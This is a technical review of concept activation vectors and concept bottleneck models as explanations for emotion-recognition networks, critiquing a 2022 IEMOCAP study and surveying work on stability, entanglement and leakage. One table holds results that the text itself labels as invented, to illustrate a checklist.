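Asokan and colleagues report no correction for testing 36 combinations. If no concept had any effect and each test had a 5% error rate, about 1.8 of the 36 would appear significant by chance. If the tests were also independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 84%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a *p*-value below 0.0014.

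Bonferroni is strict, so a researcher looking for promising concepts may prefer to limit the share of false discoveries. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) recommends such a correction when testing many directions, because without one, every discovery could be false. The standard procedure sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the 30th of 36 with 0.05 × 30/36, or 0.042. With 30 positive results, the threshold is therefore only slightly stricter than 0.05.

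Thirty positive results are also far more than the 1.8 expected by chance, so the missing correction is probably not the main problem. The 40-out-of-50 rule has an unknown error rate, and corrections work only if the *p*-values are valid.

### Kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean several things here, and the 2022 study tested only some of them.

| What changes | Tested by Asokan and colleagues? | Result |
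|---|---|---|
| The fit, with the same examples | Yes, 30 refits | Classifier accuracy barely changes |
| The sample of examples | No | Unknown |
| The layer, from unimodal to fused | Yes | The pattern over emotions changes for all three concepts |
| The target emotion | Yes, six emotions | Scores differ between emotions |
| The dataset | No | Unknown |

The 30 vectors for each concept could be equally accurate without being consistent, though Asokan and colleagues take their similar accuracies as evidence of consistency. For example, if all positive examples have the activation (1, 1) and all negative ones have (0, 0), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly. But these vectors are at right angles, and for a gradient of (1, -1) their sensitivities are 1 and -1. In practice, refits to the same data probably do give similar vectors, but the angles between them would be better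 evidence than their accuracies.

#### New samples of examples

*Adversarial TCAV* (2020) reported that concept vectors sorted pictures by concept inconsistently when the random seed changed. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how much the vectors varied with new random negative examples in networks for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of negative examples, so ten times as many examples cut it to about a tenth.

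In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV scores stayed about the same. Some inputs have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector reverses its sign. More data makes the vector more precise, but these sensitivities stay close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend fitting several vectors to separate random samples of moderate size and averaging their scores. With independent samples, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

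Schnoor and colleagues disagree with dividing up the examples. They would fit one vector to all of them and replace each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one. For utterance *i* with sensitivity *S*ᵢ, let τᵢ be the standard deviation of that sensitivity across possible samples of examples. The score for a class of *m* utterances becomes

(1/*m*) × [Φ(*S*₁/τ₁) + Φ(*S*₂/τ₂) + … + Φ(*S*ₘ/τₘ)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Under their assumptions, each term is the probability that the utterance's true sensitivity is positive.

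In the worked example with four angry utterances, a second fit lowered the TCAV score from 0.75 to 0.5. If τ is 0.4 for every utterance, the gradual score falls only from 0.65 to 0.58, because the fourth utterance, whose sensitivity changed from 0.2 to -0.2, counts as uncertain both times. But the method needs a realistic estimate of τ. Refitting to the same examples would give an estimate that is too small, and the gradual votes would again be close to yes or no.

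#### The change after fusion

The scores for pitch change most clearly between layers. Angry has the highest pitch score in the audio layer but is not among the high scores in the fused layer, where sad rises to 1. For the face concept, the score for excited falls and the score for sad rises. Happy keeps high scores for both face and polarity, and Asokan and colleagues conclude that facial change is essential for recognising happiness. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because happy utterances helped to define the face concept, and a high sensitivity score does not show that the network would fail without that concept.

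A change after fusion isn't necessarily a fault, because the network may use pitch differently once it also has the words, for example to distinguish a sad "I'm fine" from a neutral one. But the two pitch vectors are fitted separately in different layers, and the fused one may encode wording or facial movement that accompanies high pitch. The scores alone therefore don't show whether the network uses pitch differently or the vector represents something different.

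A simple check is to correlate each utterance's pitch with how closely its activation aligns with the vector. A strong correlation in the audio layer but a weak one in the fused layer would suggest that the vector's meaning had changed. A negative correlation would suggest that the vector points the wrong way. Reversing the fused vector would change the scores to about 0 for sad and 0.01 for neutral, which is closer to what Asokan and colleagues expected, but it would also give low scores for happy and frustrated.

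The comparison may have another flaw. Asokan and colleagues do not specify whether the unimodal sensitivities refer to the emotion scores of the separately trained branch or to those of the complete network. If they refer to the branch's scores, the compared sensitivities differ in both layer and output.

A concept's effect should vary across target emotions, because a concept that raised every emotion's score equally would explain very little. But the pattern of effects should remain stable across samples. If pitch raises the score for "angry" and lowers it for "sad" in one sample of conversations, it should do the same in the next.

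#### Other datasets

*Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das, 2025) compares explanations across three datasets of acted speech, including IEMOCAP. The explanations use frequency bands rather than concepts. The method removes parts of a recording's frequency range and estimates how much each of eight bands contributes to the predicted emotion. The paper applies this method to two kinds of classifier, one that uses standard acoustic measurements and one that uses the output of a pretrained speech model.

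Each comparison tested whether two sets of ten explanations could come from the same distribution. Explanations from the two kinds of classifier on the same dataset differed significantly in 4 of 12 tests. Explanations from different datasets, with the same kind of classifier, differed significantly in 15 of 24. Anger was particularly unstable, with significant differences in five of six comparisons between datasets. With ten explanations per group, the tests could miss real differences, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove agreement. Because the classifiers were trained separately on each dataset, part of the instability could also come from their having learned different cues.

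A concept's importance can also depend on the dataset. Zhang and Hain fine-tuned their language models on transcripts and voice descriptions, then removed one description at a time and measured the change in macro-F1, the average F1 score over all emotions. On CREMA-D, where actors speak fixed neutral sentences, removing any one of five voice descriptions lowered one model's score by 2.5 to 6.3 percentage points. On IEMOCAP, removing the pitch level lowered the score by less than 0.6 points, while removing the loudness level lowered it by 2.1. On MELD, a set of television dialogues, no removal changed the score by more than 0.3 points.

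The comparison suggests that pitch adds little on IEMOCAP once a model has the words and the other voice descriptions. These models differ greatly from BC-LSTM, however, so BC-LSTM may still use pitch. If pitch adds little to BC-LSTM too, its fused pitch scores near 1 could come from very small sensitivities that happen to have the same sign.

### Weak video, unusual pitch and "just like humans"

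Asokan and colleagues suggest that the approximate choice of face examples and the network's poor performance on video both contributed to the unexpected face scores. Poor performance could explain the scores in the video branch, but it is less convincing for the fused layer, which also has unexpected scores despite being more accurate overall. A network can also recognise emotions poorly and still respond consistently to facial movement. Comparing the scores for correctly and incorrectly classified clips would test the video performance explanation.

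For pitch, Asokan and colleagues suggest that IEMOCAP itself is unusual, because some happy and sad utterances are higher in pitch than some utterances with high arousal. Such overlap is normal. Comparing the average pitch of each group would be more informative, and they could have calculated these averages from the pitch estimates they already had.

Average pitch in other recordings mostly matches the usual expectation, although it varies by language. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) reports that average pitch in its English and German recordings is highest for angry speech, followed by happy, neutral and sad speech. In its Chinese recordings, average pitch is highest for happy speech and lowest for neutral speech. IEMOCAP is in English, so a high average pitch for sad speech would be surprising, although its acted dialogue could differ from those recordings.

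Even if IEMOCAP is unusual, that would not explain why the scores change between layers. The utterances have the same pitch at both layers, and the audio layer gives the expected high scores for angry and frustrated. The difference must come from the fused network or the fused vector.

Asokan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that emotion networks use human-understandable concepts to classify, "just like humans". They did not measure how people classify the clips. They compared the scores with expectations from psychology, and several results contradict those expectations. They treat matching scores as confirmation and attribute mismatches to the examples, the video features or the dataset, so hardly any pattern of scores could have counted against their conclusion.

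The conclusion also depends on each vector representing the concept it is named after, and the significance test does not check this. A vector meant to represent pitch can pass the test by separating male from female voices, and one meant to represent facial movement can pass by separating neutral from happy clips. The face concept passed all 12 tests, which is unsurprising given its circular labels.

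The results support only the weaker claim that some directions fitted to the example sets affect the network's emotion scores differently from directions fitted to random labels. It is not yet known whether these effects come from the face, pitch and wording.

### A design for testing stability

In a better study, the researcher would first write down predictions, for example that high pitch raises "angry" and lowers "sad", and that positive wording raises "happy" and lowers "angry". They would also choose the layers in advance and measure each concept without using the emotion labels. If correcting for each speaker's usual pitch is impractical, the researcher could use separate pitch thresholds for men and women, such as the 132.5 Hz and 210 Hz in *Describing emotions with acoustic property prompts for speech emotion recognition* (2022).

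The next step is to repeat the whole procedure with different people. USC recorded five pairs of actors, so a researcher could train the network and fit the vectors on four pairs, calculate the sensitivities on the fifth, and rotate through all five. Training several copies of the network with different random starts would show how much the results vary between copies.

Five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. If a concept had no effect, all five results would still have the same sign with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% significance threshold. The results are also not fully independent, because each pair is used for training in four of the five rotations. The study therefore needs other datasets. CREMA-D has 91 actors and MELD has real dialogue structure, and both include happy, sad, neutral and angry. MELD is the closer match for BC-LSTM because CREMA-D's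 separate sentences provide no conversational context.

Every concept should also be tested in every branch. Asokan and colleagues tested pitch only in the audio and fused layers, but a pitch vector in the text branch would be a useful control. The text branch receives no sound, so a classifier can predict pitch from it only through wording that correlates with pitch, such as angry words that actors tend to shout. If a classifier could predict pitch almost as well from the text branch as from the fused layer, the pitch vector in the fused layer might mostly encode wording.

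The researcher could test for significance with a permutation test, shuffling the concept labels within each speaker's utterances and repeating the entire fitting procedure each time. Testing all 36 combinations with a Bonferroni correction would require at least 719 shuffles, because the smallest possible *p*-value with *n* shuffles is 1/(*n* + 1). The test should use the average sensitivity instead of the TCAV score, because at the fused layer so many shuffled vectors may have scores of 0 or 1 that no concept could reach significance.

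The main result would be a table of average sensitivities with their ranges across speakers, network copies and datasets. To compare layers, the researcher could divide each sensitivity by the typical size of the shuffled sensitivities and check whether the six emotions keep the same signs and roughly the same order. If pitch raised the score for "angry" in every audio branch but in only half of the fused networks, the explanation would have to be limited to the audio branch.

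## Tests of concept vectors where the right answer is known

Nobody knows which cues BC-LSTM uses to recognise anger. If its pitch scores look odd, either the network uses pitch in an unexpected way or the test is wrong, and we cannot tell which from IEMOCAP alone. To avoid this kind of ambiguity, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues tested concept vectors in *Explaining Explainability* on artificial images, for which they had set the rules connecting concepts to classes. They did not study emotion, so the applications to emotion classifiers below are inferences from their image results.

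### Coloured shapes with known rules

The Elements dataset consists of computer-generated pictures with four objects each. Every object has a colour, shape and texture, and objects vary in size, brightness and position. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures. A class is a combination of two or three of these concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and one picture can belong to many classes.

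Every combination has its own class, so a network can only classify them all correctly by distinguishing all the colours, shapes and textures. A small convolutional network reached 99.98% accuracy on new pictures, so its score for "striped triangles" should depend on stripes and triangles. If a concept test finds that the score also depends on red, the test is probably misleading. Each picture takes 0.004 seconds to generate, so researchers can easily change the rules and train another network.

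### One concept in different layers

Suppose *v*₁ is the vector for stripes in one layer, *v*₂ is the vector for stripes in a later layer, and *f* is the part of the network between them, so that *f*(*a*₁) = *a*₂. Nicolson and colleagues call the two vectors consistent if, for every input,

*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂

Adding *v*₁ must then change the later activation by *v*₂ for every input. Even ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, breaks this condition. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises ReLU's output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of -3 leaves the output at 0, so no single *v*₂ fits both cases. The paper proves that a smooth *f* can satisfy the condition only if it is a linear function plus a function that repeats with period *v*₁, which a trained network is unlikely to be. An LSTM contains sigmoid functions, which also break the condition, so consistent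 vectors are unlikely to exist before and after BC-LSTM's fused recurrent network.

The mismatch can change the conclusion of a concept test. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the vector for "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although linear classifiers identified shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. To measure how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues compared each TCAV score with the average score of random vectors. Their consistency measure is 1 if the scores from all layers fall on the same side of that average, 0.5 if six of eight do, and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 over 690 combinations of concept and class in Elements, and 0.87 over 96 combinations in ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the Elements combinations and 14% of the ImageNet ones scored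 0.5 or less.

They suggest that vectors in different layers represent different components of a concept. When they generated pictures to match the "car" vector, earlier layers gave box-like shapes and later layers gave recognisable parts of cars.

For the same reason, Asokan and colleagues' audio and fused pitch scores may not be comparable. A researcher could avoid this problem by fitting only one pitch vector, adding it to the audio branch's activations and running the rest of the network. This would show how the same change affects both the fused activations and the final emotion scores.

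#### Global vectors

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove the disagreement between layers. The method compresses a concept's vectors from all layers to a common size, trains a small network to align them, and merges them into one global vector. A decoder then translates it back into each layer for an ordinary TCAV test. In the image network GoogLeNet, this reduced the standard deviation of the "dotted" score for the class "zebra" across layers from 0.218 to 0.019.

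The reduction is weak evidence that the global vector is better, because training penalises variation in TCAV scores across layers. A method that gave every layer the same wrong score would do just as well on this measure. He and colleagues also penalise departures from the original vectors, and "striped" still has a much higher average score for zebras (0.70) than "dotted" (0.37), which is reassuring. But they did not test the method on data with a known answer. If an emotion network used pitch in its audio branch and mostly ignored it after fusion, a global vector might hide that change.

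*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) measures how vectors for mathematical concepts change across the layers of four language models. It compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and -1 for opposite directions. A concept's vectors in adjacent layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90. Vectors for pseudo-concepts, which served as a control, changed equally fast, so the change provides no information about the concepts.

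The relations between concepts were much more stable. The pattern of similarities among all the concepts in one layer almost matched the pattern in another, with a similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. The study used the same texts at every layer, which may inflate this figure. For an emotion classifier, a researcher could check whether the pitch vector is closer to the loudness vector than to the speech-rate vector in both the audio and the fused layer. This comparison works even if the layers have different sizes, which would make the cosine between vectors from the two layers undefined.

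### Red triangles and raised voices

A vector is entangled if it also encodes a second concept. In the formal definition, the vector for red is entangled with triangles if every activation from a picture with triangles has a larger dot product with it than every activation from a picture without them. Real activations overlap too much for such a strict rule to be practical, so Nicolson and colleagues mainly compared the cosines between concept vectors. They trained networks on three versions of Elements:

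| Rule for the pictures | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|
| Any shape can have any colour | No positive association |
| Only triangles can be red | Small positive association |
| Only triangles can be red, and all triangles are red | Nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept |

The vectors for different colours pointed partly away from each other, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

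When any shape could have any colour, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, red also had a high score. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably does not use red and that the high score is misleading.

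They may be right, but the network's accuracy does not prove it. If every red object is a triangle, a network can use red as a shortcut to "triangle" without making a mistake. The examples used to fit the vector came from the same version of the dataset, so their red objects were all triangles too, and the vector could have picked up the shape even in a network that ignores colour. Testing the network on red squares would help to separate these explanations. If it labelled striped red squares as striped triangles, it would be using the shortcut. Fitting the vector to red objects of every shape would remove the bias from the examples.

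In speech, high pitch tends to occur with loudness and high arousal, and the 250 Hz rule probably makes it correlate with the speaker's sex too. Suppose a toy layer outputs one number for pitch and one for loudness, each 1 if high and 0 if low. Three of four high-pitched utterances are loud, but only one of four low-pitched ones is. The average activations are (1, 0.75) for high pitch and (0, 0.25) for low pitch, and the pitch vector is their difference, (1, 0.5). If the "angry" score depends only on loudness, with gradient (0, 1), the sensitivity is 0.5 for every utterance, so pitch gets the maximum TCAV score of 1 even though it does not affect the "angry" score.

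*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes separating correlated vectors after fitting by making them orthogonal (at right angles to each other). The simplest way is to subtract the part of the pitch vector that lies along the loudness vector. In the toy example, this overcorrects because the loudness vector, (0.5, 1), is itself entangled with pitch. The subtraction leaves a pitch vector of (0.6, -0.3), so a step towards high pitch also makes the voice quieter. Using the same number of loud utterances in both sets of pitch examples gives the correct vector, (1, 0), without subtraction.

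In a fused layer, a vector labelled "face" may also encode the words. A researcher could test this by pairing the video of one utterance with the transcript of another. If the activation's alignment with the "face" vector depends more on the transcript than on the video, the vector is mislabelled.

### Position in a picture or a conversation

A vector can also depend on where the concept appears. By the paper's definition, this happens when the vector aligns more closely with activations from pictures that have the concept in one place than with those from pictures that have it elsewhere. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left".

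In a convolutional layer, a concept vector contains a group of numbers for each position in the picture. Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of each group, which they call its spatial norm. The norms were close to zero where the examples never showed the concept, so those parts of the picture hardly affected the TCAV score. When the concept could appear anywhere, the norms were even across positions when averaged across 30 vectors, although single vectors still had larger norms at some positions.

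They also used this dependence to detect a rule they had built into the data. They trained a network on classes that included "striped triangles on the left", then tested separate vectors for stripes on the left and on the right. For that class, the left-hand vector had high scores, while the right-hand vector's scores often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors.

For an emotion classifier, the counterpart is position in time. Arguments often escalate, so high-pitched utterances may cluster near the end of a conversation. A recurrent layer may also contain information about how much of the conversation has come before, so the pitch vector could partly represent "late in the conversation". The synthetic LSTM test by Mincu and colleagues would not have revealed this, because its concepts appeared at random times.

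Spatial norms have no direct equivalent in the 2022 study because it used one row per utterance, so its vectors have no separate numbers for each time step. A researcher could instead fit one vector to early utterances and another to late ones, then compare their directions. They could also check whether utterances of equal pitch align more closely with the pitch vector later in a conversation.

### Negative examples in melanoma diagnosis

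Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to photographs of skin. They trained ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and fitted vectors for 12 clinical concepts, including regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels). They added three concepts that should not affect a diagnosis: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture.

The linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random pictures. Using pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. The TCAV scores looked sensible, since irregular features increased the score for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores for many concepts were consistent across layers.

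With the "absent" pictures as negative examples, the vector for regular vascular structures was most similar to the one for irregular vascular structures (cosine similarity 0.11), although the two concepts are opposites. This did not happen with random negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the vectors did not represent the concepts they were named after, and that neither set of clinical scores was meaningful.

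A cosine of 0.11 is small, but there is good reason to expect the two vectors to overlap. Suppose a toy layer has two numbers. The first is 2 if blood vessels are visible and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if they are regular and -1 if they are irregular. Regular vessels then give (2, 1), irregular ones (2, -1) and absent ones (0, 0). Subtracting the "absent" activation gives the vectors (2, 1) and (2, -1), whose cosine is 0.6 because both mostly represent the presence of blood vessels. Using irregular vessels as the negative examples for regular ones gives (0, 2), which represents only regularity.

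Vectors for a smile and a scowl would both mostly represent movement rather than the specific expression if their negative examples were resting faces. Asokan and colleagues list neutral utterances as the negative examples for both face and pitch, so those two vectors may share a "not neutral" component.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept activation vectors* that a concept vector can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of negative examples, and they illustrate this with an adversarial attack.

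The melanoma study also shows that changing the examples can help. Its vector for dark borders mostly represented the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the linear classifier more accurate, although the vector remained uneven. The direction of the ruler's influence remained unclear because it appeared positive at one layer and negative at another, and the two layers' accuracies differed by less than a percentage point.

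### Accurate classifiers with the wrong examples

Low accuracy was a warning sign in the melanoma study, but high accuracy would not have shown that the vectors were right. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted vectors for 148 kinds of object using positive examples that did not contain the object. For "horse", they first fitted an ordinary vector and collected pictures without horses that its classifier wrongly labelled "horse". They then used these pictures as the positive examples for a second vector. On new pictures, the second set of classifiers detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones.

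The average cosine between an object's two vectors was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary vectors rely heavily on whatever usually accompanies a concept. The cosine probably overstates this reliance, because they used the ordinary vector to select the mistaken pictures, which would make the two vectors similar anyway. The accuracy figures still show that a classifier can do well without having learned from the concept it is named after.

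The same experiment would be easy to run for pitch. A researcher could listen to the low-pitched utterances that the pitch classifier mistakes for high-pitched ones. If most are loud or come from women, the vector probably encodes loudness or the speaker's sex.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using such classifiers only to generate hypotheses, because they detect correlations. One way it lists to test those hypotheses is to measure a vector's effect on predictions, as TCAV does. However, this test does not check whether the vector represents the concept it is named after.

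### How much vectors vary

Vectors for the same concept can differ a lot between fits. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) fitted vectors with 60 concept pictures and 30 different sets of 60 random pictures. With the usual support vector machine, the average cosine between vectors for the same concept was between 0.22 and 0.45 (angles of 77 to 63 degrees), depending on the network. The classifiers were still 81% to 93% accurate on average.

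The similar accuracies of Asokan and colleagues' 30 refits therefore do not show that the vectors were similar. However, the image layers had hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and vectors have less room to differ in BC-LSTM's much smaller layers.

FastCAV replaces the support vector machine with a simple average. It takes the mean activation of the positive examples and subtracts the mean of all the examples. If *p* is the share of negative examples, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positive and negative activations, the result is

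μ₊ − [(1 − *p*)μ₊ + *p*μ₋] = *p*(μ₊ − μ₋)

FastCAV therefore gives the same direction as SignalCAV's difference between averages, even when the sets differ in size. It was on average 46 times faster than the support vector machine and about as accurate. The cosines between the directions from repeated fits were 0.60 to 0.83.

This stability arises because the positive examples stayed the same and only the average of the random pictures changed, whereas the support vector machine was retrained each time with a partly random procedure. The experiment did not test new positive examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues leave entanglement and consistency to future work. They recommend at least 60 examples per concept, but they derived this number from accuracy on images, so a set of related utterances may need to be larger.

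Wenkmann and Garreau found a similar difference between fitting methods in a language model that classifies film reviews. Their concepts were sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives, which are close to the polarity concept. The curves they fitted for one layer imply that the variance of the vectors with 300 random examples is about 0.31 for a support vector machine and 0.01 for the difference between averages. Most of the support vector machine's variance would remain no matter how many random examples they added.

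Their advice to average several smaller fits applies only to TCAV scores. For a stable vector, for example to change a model's behaviour, it is better to use as many random examples as possible in one fit. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the positive examples fixed in their theory, while Schnoor and colleagues treat both the positive and random examples as random samples. Treating both as samples suits emotion research better, because different actors or conversations would provide different examples of high pitch.

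### The case for keeping concept vectors

Nicolson and colleagues think researchers should keep using concept vectors, but they recommend fitting them in several layers, checking that the vectors for related concepts have the expected cosines, and plotting spatial norms. They also argue that the three properties can be informative. A score is more credible if layers agree, and vectors that depend on position can show whether a network treats a concept differently in different places.

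The argument could also apply to emotion classifiers. Separate vectors for early and late shouting could show whether a network responds differently to the two. A high cosine similarity between the vectors for pitch and speaker sex would be worth reporting because it could indicate a bias in the network.

Biased examples could produce the same cosine. On ImageNet, the vector for "sidewalk" resembled the one for "hedge", and many of the hedge pictures also showed a path or road. A researcher can treat entanglement as a finding about the network only after balancing the examples. This is easy with Elements because a program can generate any combination, but IEMOCAP may contain too few quiet, high-pitched utterances.

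### A checklist for pitch

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BC-LSTM's "angry" score depends on high pitch. The results in this table are invented to show how each check affects what the researcher does next.

| Check | Invented result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pair high- and low-pitched utterances by the same actor with the same emotion label, measuring pitch relative to the actor's usual pitch | 140 pairs | Enough to start |
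| Predict pitch for actors left out of the fit | 76% correct, against 50% by guessing | The layer contains pitch or something that accompanies it |
| Compare the pitch vector with vectors for speaker sex and loudness | Cosines of 0.04 and 0.60 | Pair the utterances by loudness too, and refit |
| Repeat both checks with the new pairs | 90 pairs, 69% correct, cosine with loudness 0.12 | Keep the name "high pitch" |
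| Refit with different actors | Average cosine of 0.75 between vectors | Stable enough to continue |
| Fit separate vectors to early and late utterances | Cosine of 0.70 between them, close to the value for different actors | No clear dependence on time |
| Measure the average sensitivity of the full network's "angry" score in the audio LSTM and the fused LSTM, and compare it with vectors fitted to shuffled labels | Clearly positive in the audio LSTM, no clear difference in the fused LSTM | Limit the claim to the audio LSTM |

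The checklist excludes the dense layer because its TCAV scores are all-or-nothing, and Nicolson and colleagues exclude such layers for the same reason. From these results, the researcher could report that moving the audio LSTM's activations towards high pitch raises the "angry" score, even after matching for actor, emotion label and loudness.

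## Models that must decide from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from its input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for image classification in 2020. It has the form

label = *f*(*g*(*x*))

where *x* is the clip, *g* converts it into concept values such as pitch and loudness, and *f* converts those values into an emotion label. With TCAV, a researcher searches a finished network for a direction that may or may not represent pitch. The designer of a concept bottleneck decides in advance which value represents pitch, so anyone can change that value and check whether the label changes too.

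Changing a concept tests dependence more directly than a gradient does, because a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose *g* gives an utterance a pitch of 1 and a loudness of 0.6, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The "angry" score is the smaller of the two, and the "sad" score is always 0.4, so the label is "angry". A small change in pitch leaves the "angry" score at 0.6, so the gradient for pitch is zero. But setting the pitch to 0 lowers the "angry" score to 0 and changes the label to "sad", so the label does depend on pitch.

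The result also depends on the replacement value. If the researcher sets pitch to its average of 0.5, the "angry" score falls only to 0.5 and the label stays the same. Setting pitch to 0 tests what would happen if the voice were low, whereas using the average comes closer to testing what would happen without any information about pitch.

Unlike a TCAV score, this test can explain the label given to a single clip. A job applicant could learn that the system would not have labelled her "angry" if her voice had been lower-pitched. However, the test explains only the bottleneck model's labels. BC-LSTM is a different classifier, so the bottleneck model's use of pitch is no evidence that BC-LSTM uses it.

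### Action units in a face model

*Interpretable Concept-based Deep Learning Framework for Multimodal Human Behavior Modeling* (Li and Mahmoud, 2025) applies this approach to faces and voices. Its Attention-Guided Concept Model uses action units as concepts for facial expressions, so its explanations refer to movements such as raised lip corners.

Training a network means minimising its loss, a number that grows with its errors. The usual loss for a concept bottleneck has two parts, which Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write in the form

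loss = label errors + λ × concept errors

where λ sets how much the concept errors count. Li and Mahmoud use a three-part loss, and their network also learns where in the picture each concept appears. For clips with sound, the model fuses video and audio in two stages and aligns the visual concepts with the acoustic ones.

The model labels 94.40% of the faces correctly on RAF-DB, a set of face photographs from the internet, and 65.62% on AffectNet-8, a larger set with eight emotion labels, where random guessing would get 12.5%. On Aff-Wild2, a set of videos recorded outside the laboratory, it reaches an F1 score (out of 100) of 44.95 from video alone and 47.52 with audio. As with IEMOCAP, adding a second modality helps less than one might expect.

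Li and Mahmoud also report alignment scores, which measure how well the learned concepts match the concept labels. A high score shows that a concept's representation contains the right information, but the representation may also contain other information. Like heat maps, their occlusion examples, which hide part of a face, show that the model uses a region but not which movement or other detail it uses there.

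Changing the concept value itself would be a better test. *Concept-based interpretable framework for video-based affective signal processing* (Li, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, includes concept removal and intervention among its evaluation criteria. But it leaves causal validation and studies of the people who would use the explanations to future work. Li does not assume that naming the concepts is enough for people to understand a model.

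The thesis extends the approach beyond facial expressions. Its ConceptMamba model tracks how behavioural concepts develop over a long video and uses them to assess mental health. Another model assesses attachment disorders from recordings of a child and a caregiver, using concepts such as the distance between them, the direction their bodies face and how far they lean. These concepts describe a relationship, which action units cannot do. They are also easy to measure without knowing the diagnosis, so they avoid the circularity of the face concept in the 2022 study.

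Li reports that these models remain competitive with strong networks that don't use named concepts, but this doesn't show that the concepts are responsible for the accuracy.

### Leakage

In Li and Mahmoud's tests on RAF-DB, a classifier given only action units reached 67.04% accuracy, while the full model reached about 94.4%. This suggests that much of the gain comes from information beyond the measured values of the action units.

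Some of that information could be harmless. Software often mislabels action units in uncontrolled pictures, so the full model may detect the same movements more accurately. It may also use how a movement looks, such as whether a smile is lopsided. But it could equally use the person's age, the background or anything else that tends to accompany an emotion in the photographs. A more flexible classifier might also predict emotions more accurately from the same measurements, although it seems unlikely to close a gap of 27 points.

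Leakage is information that passes through a concept bottleneck without belonging to the named concepts. It can happen even when the model detects every concept correctly. Suppose a model has only one concept, lowered brows, which is typical of both anger and sadness. It gives angry faces a value of 0.9, sad faces 0.6 and neutral faces 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the model correctly detects lowered brows in the angry and sad faces but not in the neutral ones. But the second stage can use the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 to separate anger from sadness. An explanation that cites "lowered brows" would then be misleading, since both angry and sad faces have them.

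Moreau and colleagues measure this with information theory. Their formula for task leakage is

leakage = [*I*(predicted concept; label) − *I*(true concept; label)] / *H*(label)

Here *H* is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and *I* is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. A negative result counts as zero. If the three emotions in the example are equally common, *H* is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The true concept provides 0.92 bits, because it separates neutral from the other two emotions. The predicted value identifies the emotion exactly, so it provides all 1.58 bits. The leakage is (1.58 − 0.92)/1.58, or 0.42.

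This calculation treats the concept as a yes-or-no property. If angry people in the photographs lower their brows further than sad people do, the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 reflects a real difference in movement that the concept label is too crude to record. Using action unit intensities as labels would help to distinguish such differences from leakage.

#### Accuracy as a warning sign

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that leakage follows from the usual loss. The loss penalises a concept's representation for lacking information about the concept, but not for containing anything else, so a representation that encoded the entire picture would satisfy it.

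To measure the extra information, they left some properties of the pictures out of the concept list. They then trained two small networks to predict an omitted property, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the model's internal representation. The extra information is how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the property beyond what the true concepts do, as a percentage of the total uncertainty. Each cell below gives this percentage, followed by the model's accuracy on its main task.

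| Model | MPI3D (objects) | Shapes3D (shapes in a room) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CUB (birds) | AwA2 (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 | 1.5 / 91.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| Concept embedding | 43.2 / 100.0 | 15.8 / 100.0 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 | 1.1 / 90.7 |
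| Strictest bottleneck | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

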